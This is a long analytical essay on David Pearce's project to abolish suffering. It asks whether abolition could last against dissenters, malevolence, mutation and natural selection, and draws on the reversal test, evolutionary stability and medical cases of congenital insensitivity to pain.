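# Could the abolition of suffering be undone? Permanence, malevolence and engineered hells

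## What abolishing suffering means and what would count as undoing it

Abolishing suffering means using technology to end all involuntary experience below hedonic zero in every sentient being. Hedonic zero is the point at which an experience feels neither good nor bad, so the goal covers boredom and mild regret as well as agony and grief. The proposal's best-known advocate is the British philosopher David Pearce. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would end suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so, and that the world's last unpleasant experience would be an event with an exact date.

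Pearce still holds this view and gave two long interviews about it in 2025. *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025) summarizes the proposal. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), which shares its title with the manifesto, discusses how long abolition would take and whether it would last. In it, Pearce guesses that suffering will continue for at least several more centuries, partly because genomes that produce pain will persist unless all prospective parents accept germline editing (genetic changes that pass to descendants).

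Pearce usually compares abolishing suffering to surgical anaesthesia. Power (2006), in *The End of Suffering*, a magazine article about his ideas, recalls that Zurich outlawed anaesthesia for a time and that some doctors thought labour pains beneficial. Pearce told Raal that the scattered religious opposition lasted little more than fifteen years. The comparison is decent evidence that attitudes to pain can change fast, but poor evidence about permanence, since anaesthesia has to be given again for every operation.

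### Electrodes, drugs and genes

Pearce looks to biology because he thinks nothing else would be enough. On his account, people's moods fluctuate around a partly heritable set-point, and feedback mechanisms (the "hedonic treadmill") pull them back to it, so neither winning the lottery nor social reform makes people lastingly happier. In *The Abolitionist Project*, the text of a talk, Pearce (2007) admits that this is difficult to prove. Twin studies can show that differences in happiness between people are partly genetic, but they can't by themselves show that happiness has a ceiling no improvement in circumstances could raise.

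Pearce considers three ways of changing the biology. One is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuitry through implanted electrodes. Rats with such implants press a lever for stimulation until they collapse, and the effect doesn't seem to wear off. In his talk, Pearce raises two technical objections. Wireheads would have no interest in raising children, so natural selection would work against them, and uniform bliss would destroy their sensitivity to their surroundings. He doesn't rule out wireheading for a far future in which machines do everything dull or unpleasant. In 2025 he added that the "pleasure centres" of the older literature are probably better described as "desire centres". If that's right, it's unclear how much the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

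Pearce next considers a drug that would raise the set-point for good, without tolerance or escalating doses. In his 1995 manifesto, he sees a hint of it in iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug that in the early 1950s made many patients unexpectedly cheerful after a few weeks. No drug since has come close to that goal. Pearce and Raal note that current antidepressants don't work for about half of people with depression, and that the brain's mu-opioid system, the one most involved in how good or bad a person feels, is also the one most tied to addiction. Every child would have to take even a perfect drug from birth and for life, so Pearce treats drugs as a stopgap.

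Pearce prefers genome reform. A small minority of people are what psychiatrists call hyperthymic, meaning they are consistently very happy without being manic and still respond to events. Pearce would make their temperament the norm from birth, and later raise it further with extra copies of the genes responsible. For wild animals he counts on gene drives, engineered sequences that spread through a population even when they reduce survival or reproduction enough that natural selection would ordinarily eliminate them. Genome reform is attractive for humans because they would keep most of their tastes and attachments, such as a preference for Mozart over Beethoven.

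The choice of means also affects the risk of relapse, the return of suffering after its abolition. *The Abolitionist Project* commends designer drugs for offering "readily reversible" control of consciousness, but that reversibility makes a drug-based abolition fragile, because suffering would return when deliveries stopped. Electrodes have the same weakness. Only genome reform makes freedom from suffering the default, because germline edits pass to the next generation without further action. Suffering would then return only if someone edited it back or mutations restored it.

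### Gradients of well-being

Pearce proposes to replace pain with gradients of well-being, which would serve the same function through signals that vary between good and better and never fall below hedonic zero. He told Raal that today's experience runs, schematically, from -10 to +10, and that a re-engineered mind might run from +70 to +100.

One formula that could do this multiplies the value of each experience on today's scale by 1.5 and adds 85. The worst experience goes from -10 to +70, and the best from +10 to +100. A burn at -8 becomes +73 and a pleasant meal at +4 becomes +91. The gap between them grows from 12 points to 18, so an agent that steers by differences would still pull its hand off the stove. The formula is only an illustration, and Pearce's numbers aren't measurements either. He says +70 would be orders of magnitude richer than today's peaks, but on the scale it is only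 seven times as high.

This all assumes that motivation depends on differences in hedonic level and not on the absolute level. The psychologist Brock Bastian rejects that assumption in a written exchange with Pearce. He holds that unpleasant states carry far more information for survival than pleasant ones, and he doubts that abolition is possible. Bostrom, whom Power interviewed, is more sympathetic. He thinks that some system other than pain could withdraw a hand from a hot stove, but that psychological pain is a much harder case because the rest of human motivation would need adjusting with it. Hyperthymic people are some evidence for Pearce, because they show that a high average mood is compatible with an active life, but nobody has shown that a person can live entirely above hedonic zero and stay safe.

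So three other things people might picture are not abolition. One is reducing suffering. Magnus Vinding, who edited Pearce (2017), *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, stresses in his preface that Pearce wants to end suffering, not just reduce it. Power mentions reduction as the fallback if abolition isn't possible. A society that aims to reduce suffering can continue after a bad year, but a single toothache would undo abolition.

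Abolishing suffering also differs from numbing people. A heavily sedated patient may feel nothing bad, but also loses the signals that feelings provide, and Pearce rejects drugs that work as "psychic anaesthetisers". Nor does abolition require constant maximal bliss. A mind fixed at +100 would learn nothing from its feelings because they would never vary. Abolition requires only that feelings never fall below zero, so a world whose inhabitants ranged from +1 to +3 would qualify. Pearce wants far more than that, but he says in *The Abolitionist Project* that maximising happiness is less morally urgent than ending suffering.

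Pearce usually speaks of ending involuntary suffering, which would let people volunteer to feel grief if they wanted to know what it was like. But he also told Raal that the goal is to abolish all experience below hedonic zero. If volunteers may still suffer, someone has to preserve the biology that makes suffering possible, and it could then also be used to make people suffer against their will.

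### Kinds of relapse

Some definitions of abolition include permanence. *Suffering Abolitionism* (2024), an online reference page, quotes one containing the phrase "a permanent absence of involuntary pain and suffering". Under that definition abolition can't be undone, because any return of suffering would mean that abolition had never happened. It is more useful to leave permanence out of the definition and ask separately whether abolition would last.

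In a local relapse, suffering returns in only one place or group, such as a settlement that restores old genomes. In a general relapse, it returns across most or all sentient life. A local relapse can become general if its cause spreads, as a heritable trait would if its carriers had more offspring than others.

Suffering could also appear in new kinds of mind, even if every existing animal stayed free of it. Pearce thinks digital computers can't be such minds. He argues that binding, the way a brain's many separate processes make up one unified experience, depends on quantum effects that ordinary computation excludes, so no program could have a pleasure-pain axis. He calls this a minority view, proposes an experimental test of it, and concedes to Joy that if he is wrong the abolitionist project "would be transformed". His safeguards against relapse are genetic, so they would not apply to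 programs, which have no genome.

Suffering in two other cases would not count as relapse. Pearce imagines a reservation of ideological holdouts who refuse to have their genomes edited; while they suffer, abolition is still incomplete. Bostrom points out that an infinite universe would contain sentient species too far away for anyone here ever to affect. Suffering among them is beyond the project's reach, and Pearce limits the goal to the region of space and time that present actions can influence.

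### What a relapse needs

Suffering can return only if three conditions are met. There must be a driver, which may be someone's motive or a blind process such as mutation. There must be the means, either bodies or machines capable of suffering or the knowledge and equipment to make them. And there must be no restraint strong enough to prevent its return.

Suppose a suffering-free world contains one laboratory with a gene editor, mouse embryos and a file listing the genetic differences between its painless mice and their ancestors. A technician there could breed a mouse that feels pain. That won't happen if no one at the laboratory wants to do it. It also can't happen, at least for now, if the file and the embryos are gone. If someone has both the wish and the means, an inspector who checks every embryo would still prevent the birth. In this one case, it is enough to remove the driver (the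 wish) or the means, or to add a restraint (the inspector).

Knowledge is the hardest of these to remove. A gene editor can be locked away, but a file can exist in many copies, and removing the knowledge in it means destroying every copy and ensuring that nobody rediscovers it. Old bones and museum specimens would help anyone trying to do so. The safeguards also depend on this knowledge. Pearce's plan is to establish the exact physical conditions for states below zero and then, as he told Joy, "ring-fence the Evil Zone with multiple genetic safeguards". Inspectors have to know what a gene for pain looks like to find one, so a world that forgot how suffering works would lose the ability to detect such genes as well as the ability to make them. Forgetting wouldn't stop mutations from bringing those genes back, and it would leave people unable to detect them.

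Malevolence is a disposition to harm others or disregard their suffering that includes sadistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic traits. It is the most obvious motive for a deliberate relapse. Value drift is change over time, intended or not, in what a person, society or AI system aims at. It can create a motive for relapse or weaken a restraint against it. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time, whether that feature is the abolition of suffering or a bad order. An s-risk is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. A relapse on that scale would leave the world worse off than if suffering had never been abolished.

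### Three senses of "irreversible"

Pearce has not always claimed the same degree of permanence. In 1995 he wrote that whether unpleasant states occur would depend purely on what people decide, and that re-creating today's ordinary consciousness might one day be illegal, which presupposes that people could still do it. By 2025 he was telling Joy that unpleasant states could become "physiologically impossible - and ultimately inconceivable". The word "irreversible" can therefore refer to at least three different claims.

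The strongest claim is that suffering physically can't return. Taken literally, this is false, because nervous systems that suffer have existed, so the laws of physics allow them. Pearce can defend the narrower claim that a particular body, with its edited genome, can't suffer, much as a human body can't photosynthesise. Somebody could still build a different body that can suffer.

A second claim is that suffering is very unlikely to return. This means little without a time period. If the chance of a relapse is one in ten thousand each year, and the years are independent, a suffering-free world has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years.

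The weakest claim is that suffering could return but no one would want it to. This depends on everyone agreeing, including people not yet born, and even unanimous agreement would not prevent suffering from returning through accident or mutation.

Arguments about permanence often establish one claim, such as that a return of suffering is unwanted, and then assume another, such as that it is improbable. Pearce asks whether anyone would urge a civilisation of happy aliens to bring back its ancestral suffering. However people answer, the thought experiment can support only the claim that a return is unwanted. Natural selection doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a reply to the worry that it would restore pain has to show that a return is improbable even if no one seeks it. The hope of eliminating malevolence concerns what people want, but it also requires exceptions to be very improbable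 in every generation, because a single one may be enough where the means are available. A lock-in through artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that humans do) would aim to make a return just as improbable through restraint, without needing everyone to agree.

Permanence also raises fewer ethical problems if nobody wants suffering back, because it then deprives no one of an option they would have taken. But if some people do want it back, for themselves or for others, making its return improbable requires somebody to hold the power to stop them for as long as the guarantee is supposed to last.

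## Would anyone choose to bring suffering back?

The simplest way for abolition to last would be for nobody to want it undone, since no one would then have to police anything. Pearce's writings and interviews contain most of an argument that this is how things would go, although he doesn't lay it out step by step. As numbered premises it runs:

1. Beings without suffering would compare their state with ours and prefer their own.
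2. They would have no aim that needed suffering.
3. Nobody will restore what nobody wants and nothing needs.

If all three are true, suffering would not return by choice.

### Happy aliens

Pearce supports this mainly with his thought experiment about the happy aliens. He told Raal that he doubts more than a tiny fraction of people would seriously urge the aliens to bring suffering back. He added to Liljenberg (2024), in *The Painless Future* for the magazine FARSIGHT, that the aliens "would think we were psychotic". He uses the scenario to expose status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. People who defend suffering as part of human life mostly stop defending it when they imagine a place without it.

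The geneticist George Church asks a similar question in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *On the future of computation synthetic biology and life with George Church*. He imagines future life on another planet and asks whether "we would be willing to come back" to the present. He reverses the question because people give a good deal of respect to the way things have been, and the reversal removes that advantage. Church's version is closer to what permanence requires because he asks people to choose for themselves from inside the better world, while Pearce asks outsiders what they would advise.

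Both men put the question to people who know what pain is, though. The choice would actually fall to beings who don't.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, turned this kind of question into a procedure. They designed it for disputes about raising human intelligence, but they also mention emotional well-being as a possible use. A critic who thinks that changing some quantity would have bad consequences overall is asked whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If the critic says yes, they have to explain why the present value can't be improved on. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that most quantities have few local optima, meaning values from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

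Someone who opposes cutting the world's suffering by a tenth almost certainly wouldn't want a tenth more either, so they need to explain why today's amount is about right. They might say that evolution has already set our capacity for pain at a good level. Bostrom and Ord answer that natural selection favours reproduction, which needn't make lives go well. Other possible reasons for keeping today's amount are the burden of the transition, the risk of unforeseen harm, and the worry that a radical change would replace existing people with different ones.

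Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test takes these reasons into account. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent gene therapy can offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than before. If adding fresh poison to prevent this seems absurd, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. The same argument works with a pollutant that lowers mood. Hardly anyone would put the pollutant back once it had cleared, which is good evidence for premise 1, at least for people who remember being less happy.

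The evidence is weaker for complete abolition. Bostrom and Ord say the simple test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. A person can consistently want far less suffering than there is now and still want a little. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way to meet its burden of proof.

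After abolition, the status quo would be a world without suffering, so its defenders would face the test. Suppose a dissident proposes adding a little pain and the majority refuses. The dissident can't ask whether they would prefer less pain, because there is none to remove. The majority therefore avoids the test, but that doesn't show they are right, because the test can only show that someone needs to explain their position.

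Status quo bias would help abolition last. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable service. The same bias would make many people, though not all, want to keep a painless world simply because they already had it.

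### A historian who wants to know what pain was like

Premise 1 assumes that beings who have never suffered can compare their state with ours. A historian of the twenty-first century might live in a world where experience runs from +70 to +100 on Pearce's illustrative scale. She has hospital records and war memoirs, and she knows which nerves fire when someone burns a hand, but she doesn't know how the burn felt. When she tries to imagine something worse than her own worst day, she imagines only a slightly less pleasant version of it. She wishes nobody harm, but she reasonably thinks that a historian who doesn't understand pain is missing a large part of her subject.

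She could ask a technician to give her the capacity for pain for one minute. Because she volunteers, this isn't a relapse. Suppose she feels a burn at -8 and within seconds wants it to stop. If she has a switch, she turns the pain off. If the device runs on a timer she can't override, the rest of the minute is involuntary, and suffering has returned in one person, who consented before she could know what she was agreeing to.

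Once back at +85, the historian might not warn others against pain, because she might not fully remember how bad it was. Pearce argues in his manifesto that memory depends on a person's present state, so much of pain's "sheer dreadfulness" is out of reach once it has passed. *If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, an unsigned reply to the manifesto, quotes this passage. The historian would remember wanting the pain to stop, but she might still find the experience interesting enough to recommend to her students.

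A minute of pain wouldn't tell her what it was like to live with it for years. To learn that, she might want a person with an unedited genome to grow up, suffer and describe it. Nobody can consent to being created for that purpose. Creating such a person would be a relapse caused by a wish to learn.

The historian could have good reason to leave pain alone without ever having felt it. People avoid poisons they have never tasted because others have told them what happens, and the archives would hold plenty of testimony about pain. People can also care about those who suffer without suffering much themselves. Pearce told Liljenberg about Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who, by his account, is never anxious, depressed or in pain. She is a retired schoolteacher and a vegan, and works with disabled children. But she is a single case, and she has spent her life among people who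 visibly suffer, which the historian's contemporaries would not. Testimony would probably persuade most of them, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know what pain feels like.

### Aims that might need suffering

Pearce's defence of premise 2 relies on "functional analogues", states that do the job of pain without feeling bad. In *Objections*, his replies to critics on his website HedWeb, he points out that engineers already build robots that avoid damage and feel nothing. If something painless can do the same work, he argues, only "the most misanthropic nihilist" would want agony for its own sake. Church compares the replacement to a warning light on a dashboard. He notes that people born unable to feel pain chew their lips and jump from heights, so the replacement has to be an alarm that nobody can ignore. He thinks it might work better than pain, because people could prioritise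 its signals.

Pearce concedes that unpleasantness might turn out to be necessary for some acts of judgement or self-examination. If people valued those acts enough, he writes, abolition might have "a more restricted appeal".

Even if functional analogues work perfectly, they help only where suffering is a means to something else. Some people might want an outcome that includes suffering, and a painless substitute would not give them what they want.

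Meaning is the least convincing example. Bastian argues that people take good things for granted when they can't imagine life without them, and that they learn, grow and find meaning through adversity, loss and failure. Pearce told Raal that nobody would tell a person in lifelong pain that they weren't really suffering because they had no happiness to compare it with. If people can suffer without contrast, they can probably enjoy things without it too, and anyone who wants contrast could get it from the difference between +70 and +100. He adds that depression drains life of meaning, while intense pleasure makes experiences seem more meaningful. This is a good answer to someone who wants to feel that life is meaningful, but a less good one to someone who values having come through real hardship more than the feeling of meaning.

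Grief raises the question of authenticity. Pearce told Liljenberg that he would want his death to diminish his friends' well-being without making them suffer. A friend's well-being might then drop from +90 to +72. Someone could object that this isn't grief, and that an honest response to losing a friend hurts. A commenter on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog makes a related complaint that hedonism (the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves) leaves out the connection between truth and a good life.

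Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imaginary device that would give its user any experience they liked. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for an exclusively hedonistic view of value?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Joshua Greene and Peter Singer attribute such refusals to status quo bias. That explanation wouldn't work for someone in a painless world who wanted to grieve, since grief would be a change from what they were used to.

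People might also bring suffering back for the sake of art. Liljenberg asked Pearce whether we should lament a future in which people find Shakespeare's tragedies incomprehensible. Pearce replied that artificial intelligence shows beautiful work is possible without suffering, and that he often prefers the images he makes with it to anything in the Louvre. His reply addresses making new art but not understanding *King Lear*. A theatre company that cared enough might let its audience feel real sorrow for an evening so that they could understand the play.

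People who seek meaning, grief or tragedy mostly want to suffer themselves, so they needn't cause a relapse, but people who want to punish others might. Murder would still be possible in a world without pain. Prison and reduced pleasure might deter the next murderer, but retributivists think the guilty deserve to suffer, and an offender serving his sentence at +70 wouldn't be suffering. To give him the punishment they think he deserves, someone would have to alter his body against his will so that he could suffer. Perhaps the desire for retribution would fade along with anger and resentment. But people can believe that the guilty deserve to suffer without feeling angry, and HedWeb lists all the major religions, with the ambiguous exception of Buddhism, as inconsistent with abolition.

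Faithfully simulating the past would also involve others. HedWeb's *Objections* includes a challenge to Pearce's claim that re-creating suffering is inconceivable. It draws on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, we are probably living in one. In that case, our descendants either brought suffering back or never abolished it.

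The inference can also be reversed. *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), offers Pearce's abolitionism as a possible weak point in Bostrom's argument. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that moral concern has widened over time, so simulators would most probably regard simulated beings as moral subjects. If Facal is right, most simulators would refuse to simulate a plague with real victims, though his claim is probabilistic and allows exceptions. If Pearce is right about digital computers, such simulations would have no victims.

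### Is wanting to suffer a confusion?

A defender of premises 1 and 2 could say that all these people are mistaken about what they want. *If Psychological Hedonism Is True* makes this argument, defining psychological hedonism as the claim that nobody can choose something they dislike over something they like. People only seem to do so because they aren't yet feeling what the choice will bring. A preference for large-scale suffering therefore "would not survive a vivid realisation" of what it involved. The philosopher Richard Brandt made vivid understanding part of his definition of rationality, so the essay concludes that rational people try to maximise happiness.

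Pearce treats masochism similarly. He wrote on an internet philosophy forum that masochists love the release of the body's own opioids as much as anyone, so they merely confirm "the sovereignty of the pleasure-pain axis".

The argument cannot guarantee that suffering would never return, because the essay also holds that people truly understand suffering only while they are suffering. In a world without suffering, nobody would have the understanding that is supposed to deter them from bringing it back, and the historian could gain that understanding only by bringing suffering back first.

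The argument also depends partly on how suffering is defined. In *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, a critique that Pearce published on his site HedWeb, an anonymous academic argues that if suffering means any feeling a person dislikes, voluntary suffering can't exist. People can still choose to do things that lead to suffering, for religious reasons for example. A pilgrim who walks until his feet bleed has chosen a painful walk, whether or not the definition allows his suffering to count as voluntary.

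Some people have also turned down relief even though they understood suffering perfectly well. In 1957 French paratroopers in Algiers tortured the journalist Henri Alleg, who refused to talk. In *A terrible argument for negative utilitarianism*, jacktlab uses Alleg's case against the claim that relief takes precedence over everything else while a person is suffering. The case is awkward for psychological hedonism too. Perhaps Alleg expected to feel even worse if he talked, but if every choice counts as a choice of the more pleasant option, the theory fits whatever people do and can't be used to predict that they won't bring suffering back.

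### One dissenter may be enough

Pearce claims that no more than a tiny fraction of people would urge the aliens to restore suffering, but Premise 3 requires that nobody would. In a population of ten billion, one person in a million is ten thousand people. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of wanting suffering back, independently of everyone else, ten people would want it back on average, and the chance that nobody would is about one in 22,000. These figures are illustrative. Each new generation would also bring new people and perhaps new values.

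How much this matters depends on how hard it would be to restore suffering. If it took a huge laboratory and a thousand staff, a few dissenters would have to persuade many others, and near-unanimity would be good protection. But one person could do it if all it took was a gene editor and a file of the old gene sequences. Pearce has reason to expect something closer to the second case. He told Liljenberg that only a few genes seem to determine how much people can suffer, which is part of why he thinks abolition is feasible. If a few edits can remove most suffering, a few edits might bring it back, at least until later changes have made the old genes incompatible with the rest of the genome.

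Everyone else might well stop the dissenter, but abolition would then depend on restraining people, and the argument from preference was attractive because it didn't require that. Pearce has said that even a hint of compulsion distresses people and so defeats a utilitarian's own ends. That reason for leaving the dissenter alone would no longer apply in a world where nobody could feel distress.

The anonymous critic on HedWeb would rather give fewer people a reason to rebel. He objects that Pearce predicts the end of all suffering without allowing for people who would seriously choose to keep some. His alternative, "Abolitionism light", would abolish unbearable suffering and despair but let people who like to feel sad now and then go on doing so. However, the biology of suffering would then stay in general use, which would make it much easier for someone to bring back more than mild sadness.

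### Other people's pain

The aliens don't want to suffer, and neither would most people in a painless world, but we can infer little from that about how they would treat others. Most people today dislike pain, yet many of them eat meat from factory farms. According to the anonymous critic, Pearce thinks such people are morally apathetic rather than malevolent. If so, people can sustain a great deal of suffering through ordinary indifference, even though they would hate to undergo it themselves.

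Psychological hedonism makes this problem worse. If people can pursue only what they themselves like, someone who profits from another's pain, or enjoys it, has a motive to cause it and no motive to stop. *If Psychological Hedonism Is True* tries to supply one by appealing to Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. It argues that if the boundary between one person's future experiences and another's is an illusion, someone who fully understood another person's suffering could no more choose it than their own.

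Pearce's argument is similar to Raal's. He argues that from a God's-eye view, nobody's pain matters less than anyone else's, and that a sceptic who could feel another person's agony through a link between their brains would act accordingly. He compares such a sceptic to mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel sensations they see in others.

This may be sound as ethics, but it works as a forecast only if everyone able to cause suffering either shares the victim's experience or gives up the ordinary belief in separate selves. People who hurt others seldom volunteer to feel what their victims feel, and in a painless world they could not do so until someone had already caused pain.

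Pearce told Raal that when a meat-eater says "Bacon, yum!", part of him wishes the person could feel a hint of what a factory-farmed pig feels and so reconsider. He said the wish isn't vengeful, and he immediately restated the goal of abolishing suffering completely. The wish is harmless, but it shows that even a committed abolitionist can see a use for someone else's pain. A teacher in a painless world might think the same about a careless student.

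In HedWeb's *Objections*, Pearce argues that people needn't be utilitarians to support abolition, because "what's indispensable is an absence of malice". That is reasonable as a claim about who could endorse the project, but permanence would also require an absence of malice, and none of the three premises establishes it. A sadist in a painless world could prefer his own bliss to our condition, as premise 1 says. He would still want his victim to feel pain, so a functional analogue of suffering would be useless to him.

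Pearce also can't assume that happiness would make people kind. The anonymous critic cites the psychologist Joe Forgas, who found that happy people pay less attention to the outside world and to social norms. The critic notes that Pearce's solution is to improve people morally as well as make them happier, but moral improvement is a separate project that could fail.

Even if malice were removed, the historian, the retributivist and the simulator could still restore suffering. But they would have some reason to stop, unlike someone who enjoys other people's pain. The historian is finished when she understands, and the retributivist when the sentence is served.

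## Whether natural selection and competition would restore suffering

The historian, the retributivist and the sadist would each have to decide to bring suffering back, but natural selection could restore it even if nobody wanted it. If a mutation restored the capacity for pain, and its carriers raised more children than everyone else, that capacity would spread through the population.

### Evolutionary stability

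Biologists call a strategy (any inherited way of living or behaving) evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative does better once nearly everyone has it. John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the formal definition in 1973. Write E(A, B) for the number of offspring that an individual with strategy A can expect when those around it have strategy B. Strategy S is stable against a variant T if either

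- E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

The second line covers a variant that does equally well while it is rare but loses ground once its carriers start meeting each other.

If painless people raise 2.00 children on average and the few who feel pain raise 2.02, a life without pain isn't evolutionarily stable, and the number of people who feel pain grows by 1% relative to everyone else in each generation. Stability is defined by the number of offspring, regardless of how people feel.

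In the replies to critics that accompany his manifesto, Pearce considers the objection that invincibly happy people would be more vulnerable than anxious, discontented ones, so "mean-spirited defector mutants" would replace them. He answers that this confuses whether people could stay innately happy with whether they could stay innately unselfish. Selection for exploitative behaviour is relevant to whether malevolence could be eliminated, but pain could return even among perfectly kind people.

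Pearce accepts that uniform bliss would be unstable but defends gradients of well-being. The number of children people have depends on what they do, so if a painless alarm protects them as well as pain would, pain has no reproductive advantage and natural selection won't bring it back.

On HedWeb he goes further, predicting that the genes behind the texture of suffering (what it feels like) will disappear because that texture "isn't adaptive per se". That doesn't follow, because if a painful alarm and a painless one led to exactly the same behaviour, selection would neither spread pain nor remove it. If the painless alarm worked even slightly worse, selection would favour the painful one for its effect on behaviour, whether or not its texture was adaptive in itself.

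### People born without pain

People with two broken copies of SCN9A, a gene for a sodium channel that is abundant in pain-sensing nerve cells, are born unable to feel pain. They also have no sense of smell, but are otherwise close to normal.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three girls from one Bedouin family, aged 15, 5 and 3. All three had scars from burns and cuts, and limbs deformed by old fractures and bone infections. They had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. One had a broken shoulder that was noticed only because it swelled. Their intelligence was normal, and they could feel a light touch or a pinprick.

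*A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, another case report, lists such injuries among the reasons why children with congenital insensitivity to pain have a lower life expectancy. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the condition led to the destruction of bones and joints. Before modern medicine, carriers of mutations like these would almost certainly have had fewer children.

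Cox and colleagues also describe a British girl who began biting her fingers at six months. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, her doctors mistook it for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. By five she had learned, through teaching and reasoning, to stop biting her fingers, and she got upset when she saw blood. Rules and visible signs of injury had partly replaced pain in protecting her. But if getting upset at the sight of blood protects her, she still depends on an unpleasant feeling.

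Jo Cameron, the retired teacher whom Pearce cites, has done much better. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66, she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a thumb-base operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning, though her wounds healed quickly. She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and reported that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence.

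Her condition comes from a common variant of the FAAH gen​e that makes its enzyme less active, and a deletion of 8,131 DNA bases in a neighbouring gene called FAAH-OUT. The FAAH enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The concentration of anandamide in Cameron's blood was 70 per cent higher than in the four people Habib and colleagues compared her with.

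She is good evidence that a person can live an active life and raise two children with very little pain or anxiety. But she isn't free of suffering, since a dose of morphine gave her two days of severe nausea and vomiting. Surgeons also replaced one of her hips because it was badly worn, though it had never hurt. Without surgery, a hunter-gatherer who walked on such a hip until it failed would have been in serious trouble.

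These cases can't settle whether a warning has to hurt. The girls with SCN9A mutations lack most of the signal as well as the unpleasant feeling, because their nerves don't transmit it. Cameron, who noticed her burns only by their smell, also lacks much of the signal. Their injuries show that people need to know when something is damaging their bodies. To find out whether the warning must be unpleasant, someone would have to study people who receive the full signal and have a strong motive to act on it, but don't find it unpleasant.

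The closest medical parallel to Pearce's proposal is pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage. Patients recognise pain but it doesn't bother them, and they often do little to avoid it. This is some evidence against Pearce, because it suggests that information about harm isn't enough to make people avoid it. But Pearce would replace the motive that these patients have lost.

Smaller reductions in pain seem compatible with natural selection. Habib and colleagues report that the less active FAAH variant makes up 26 per cent of all copies of the gene. In a group of women having surgery for breast cancer, those with two copies of the variant were less sensitive to cold pain and needed fewer painkillers afterwards. If every small loss of sensitivity harmed survival or reproduction, the variant would probably be rarer, although it may have other effects that compensate.

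### How fast a pain gene could spread

Suppose, purely for illustration, that engineers abolish pain by changing one DNA base in both copies of a single gene in everyone. This isn't absurd, since a change to one base explains the Bedouin girls' condition. Ten billion people carry 20 billion copies of the gene. If each copy has a 1 in 100 million chance per generation of mutating back, about 200 restored copies arise in each generation:

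20,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 200

That chance is close to the human mutation rate per base. One working copy of a gene like SCN9A is enough to feel pain, so about 200 people would feel it.

Suppose also that carriers of a restored copy have 1 per cent more children on average (s = 0.01). Most new copies still die out by chance, because their carriers have no children or pass on only the other copy. A standard result in population genetics is that a new copy with a small advantage survives with a probability of about 2s. Here that is 2 per cent, so about 4 of the 200 will spread.

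They would spread slowly. The time one copy needs to replace all the others is roughly

(2 / s) × ln(20,000,000,000) ≈ 200 × 23.7 ≈ 4,700 generations,

or nearly 120,000 years at 25 years per generation. That is for a single copy spreading by itself. Because new ones keep arising, all the restored copies together would make up half of the total after about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years.

If inspectors found and corrected 1 in 100 carriers in each generation, they would cancel the carriers' 1% advantage, because 1.01 × 0.99 is almost exactly 1. Suffering could therefore become widespread again by this route only if a civilisation stopped checking genomes for tens of thousands of years.

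Preventing local relapses is much harder. In every generation, 200 such people would still be born unless inspectors found the roughly one embryo in 50 million that carries the risk, every time. An inspection system good enough to protect the species could easily miss a few people who suffer.

Wild animals would have less time. At the same rates, mice with four generations a year would reach the halfway point in about 350 years. Wild animals also don't choose their offspring's genes, so someone else would have to monitor those genes. Gene drives don't remove the problem, because mutations can make DNA resistant to a drive, and those mutations spread if the drive makes its carriers less likely to survive or reproduce.

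Engineers could make reversion far less likely by deleting a long stretch of DNA instead of changing one base. A single mutation can reverse a one-base change, but no ordinary mutation can restore thousands of missing bases. A random sequence as long as Cameron's deletion would have about a 1 in 10^4,895 chance of matching the lost one. The original sequence could return only from someone who still carried it or from a stored copy.

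Everyone would need the deletion on both chromosomes, though. Cameron has it on only one. Her son inherited it and feels less pain than usual, though more than she does. Her daughter didn't inherit it and appears to feel pain normally. This required no new mutation, because a child receives only one of each parent's two copies.

Even a complete deletion wouldn't permanently rule out pain, because mutations in other genes might restore it through a different mechanism. Nobody knows how likely that is.

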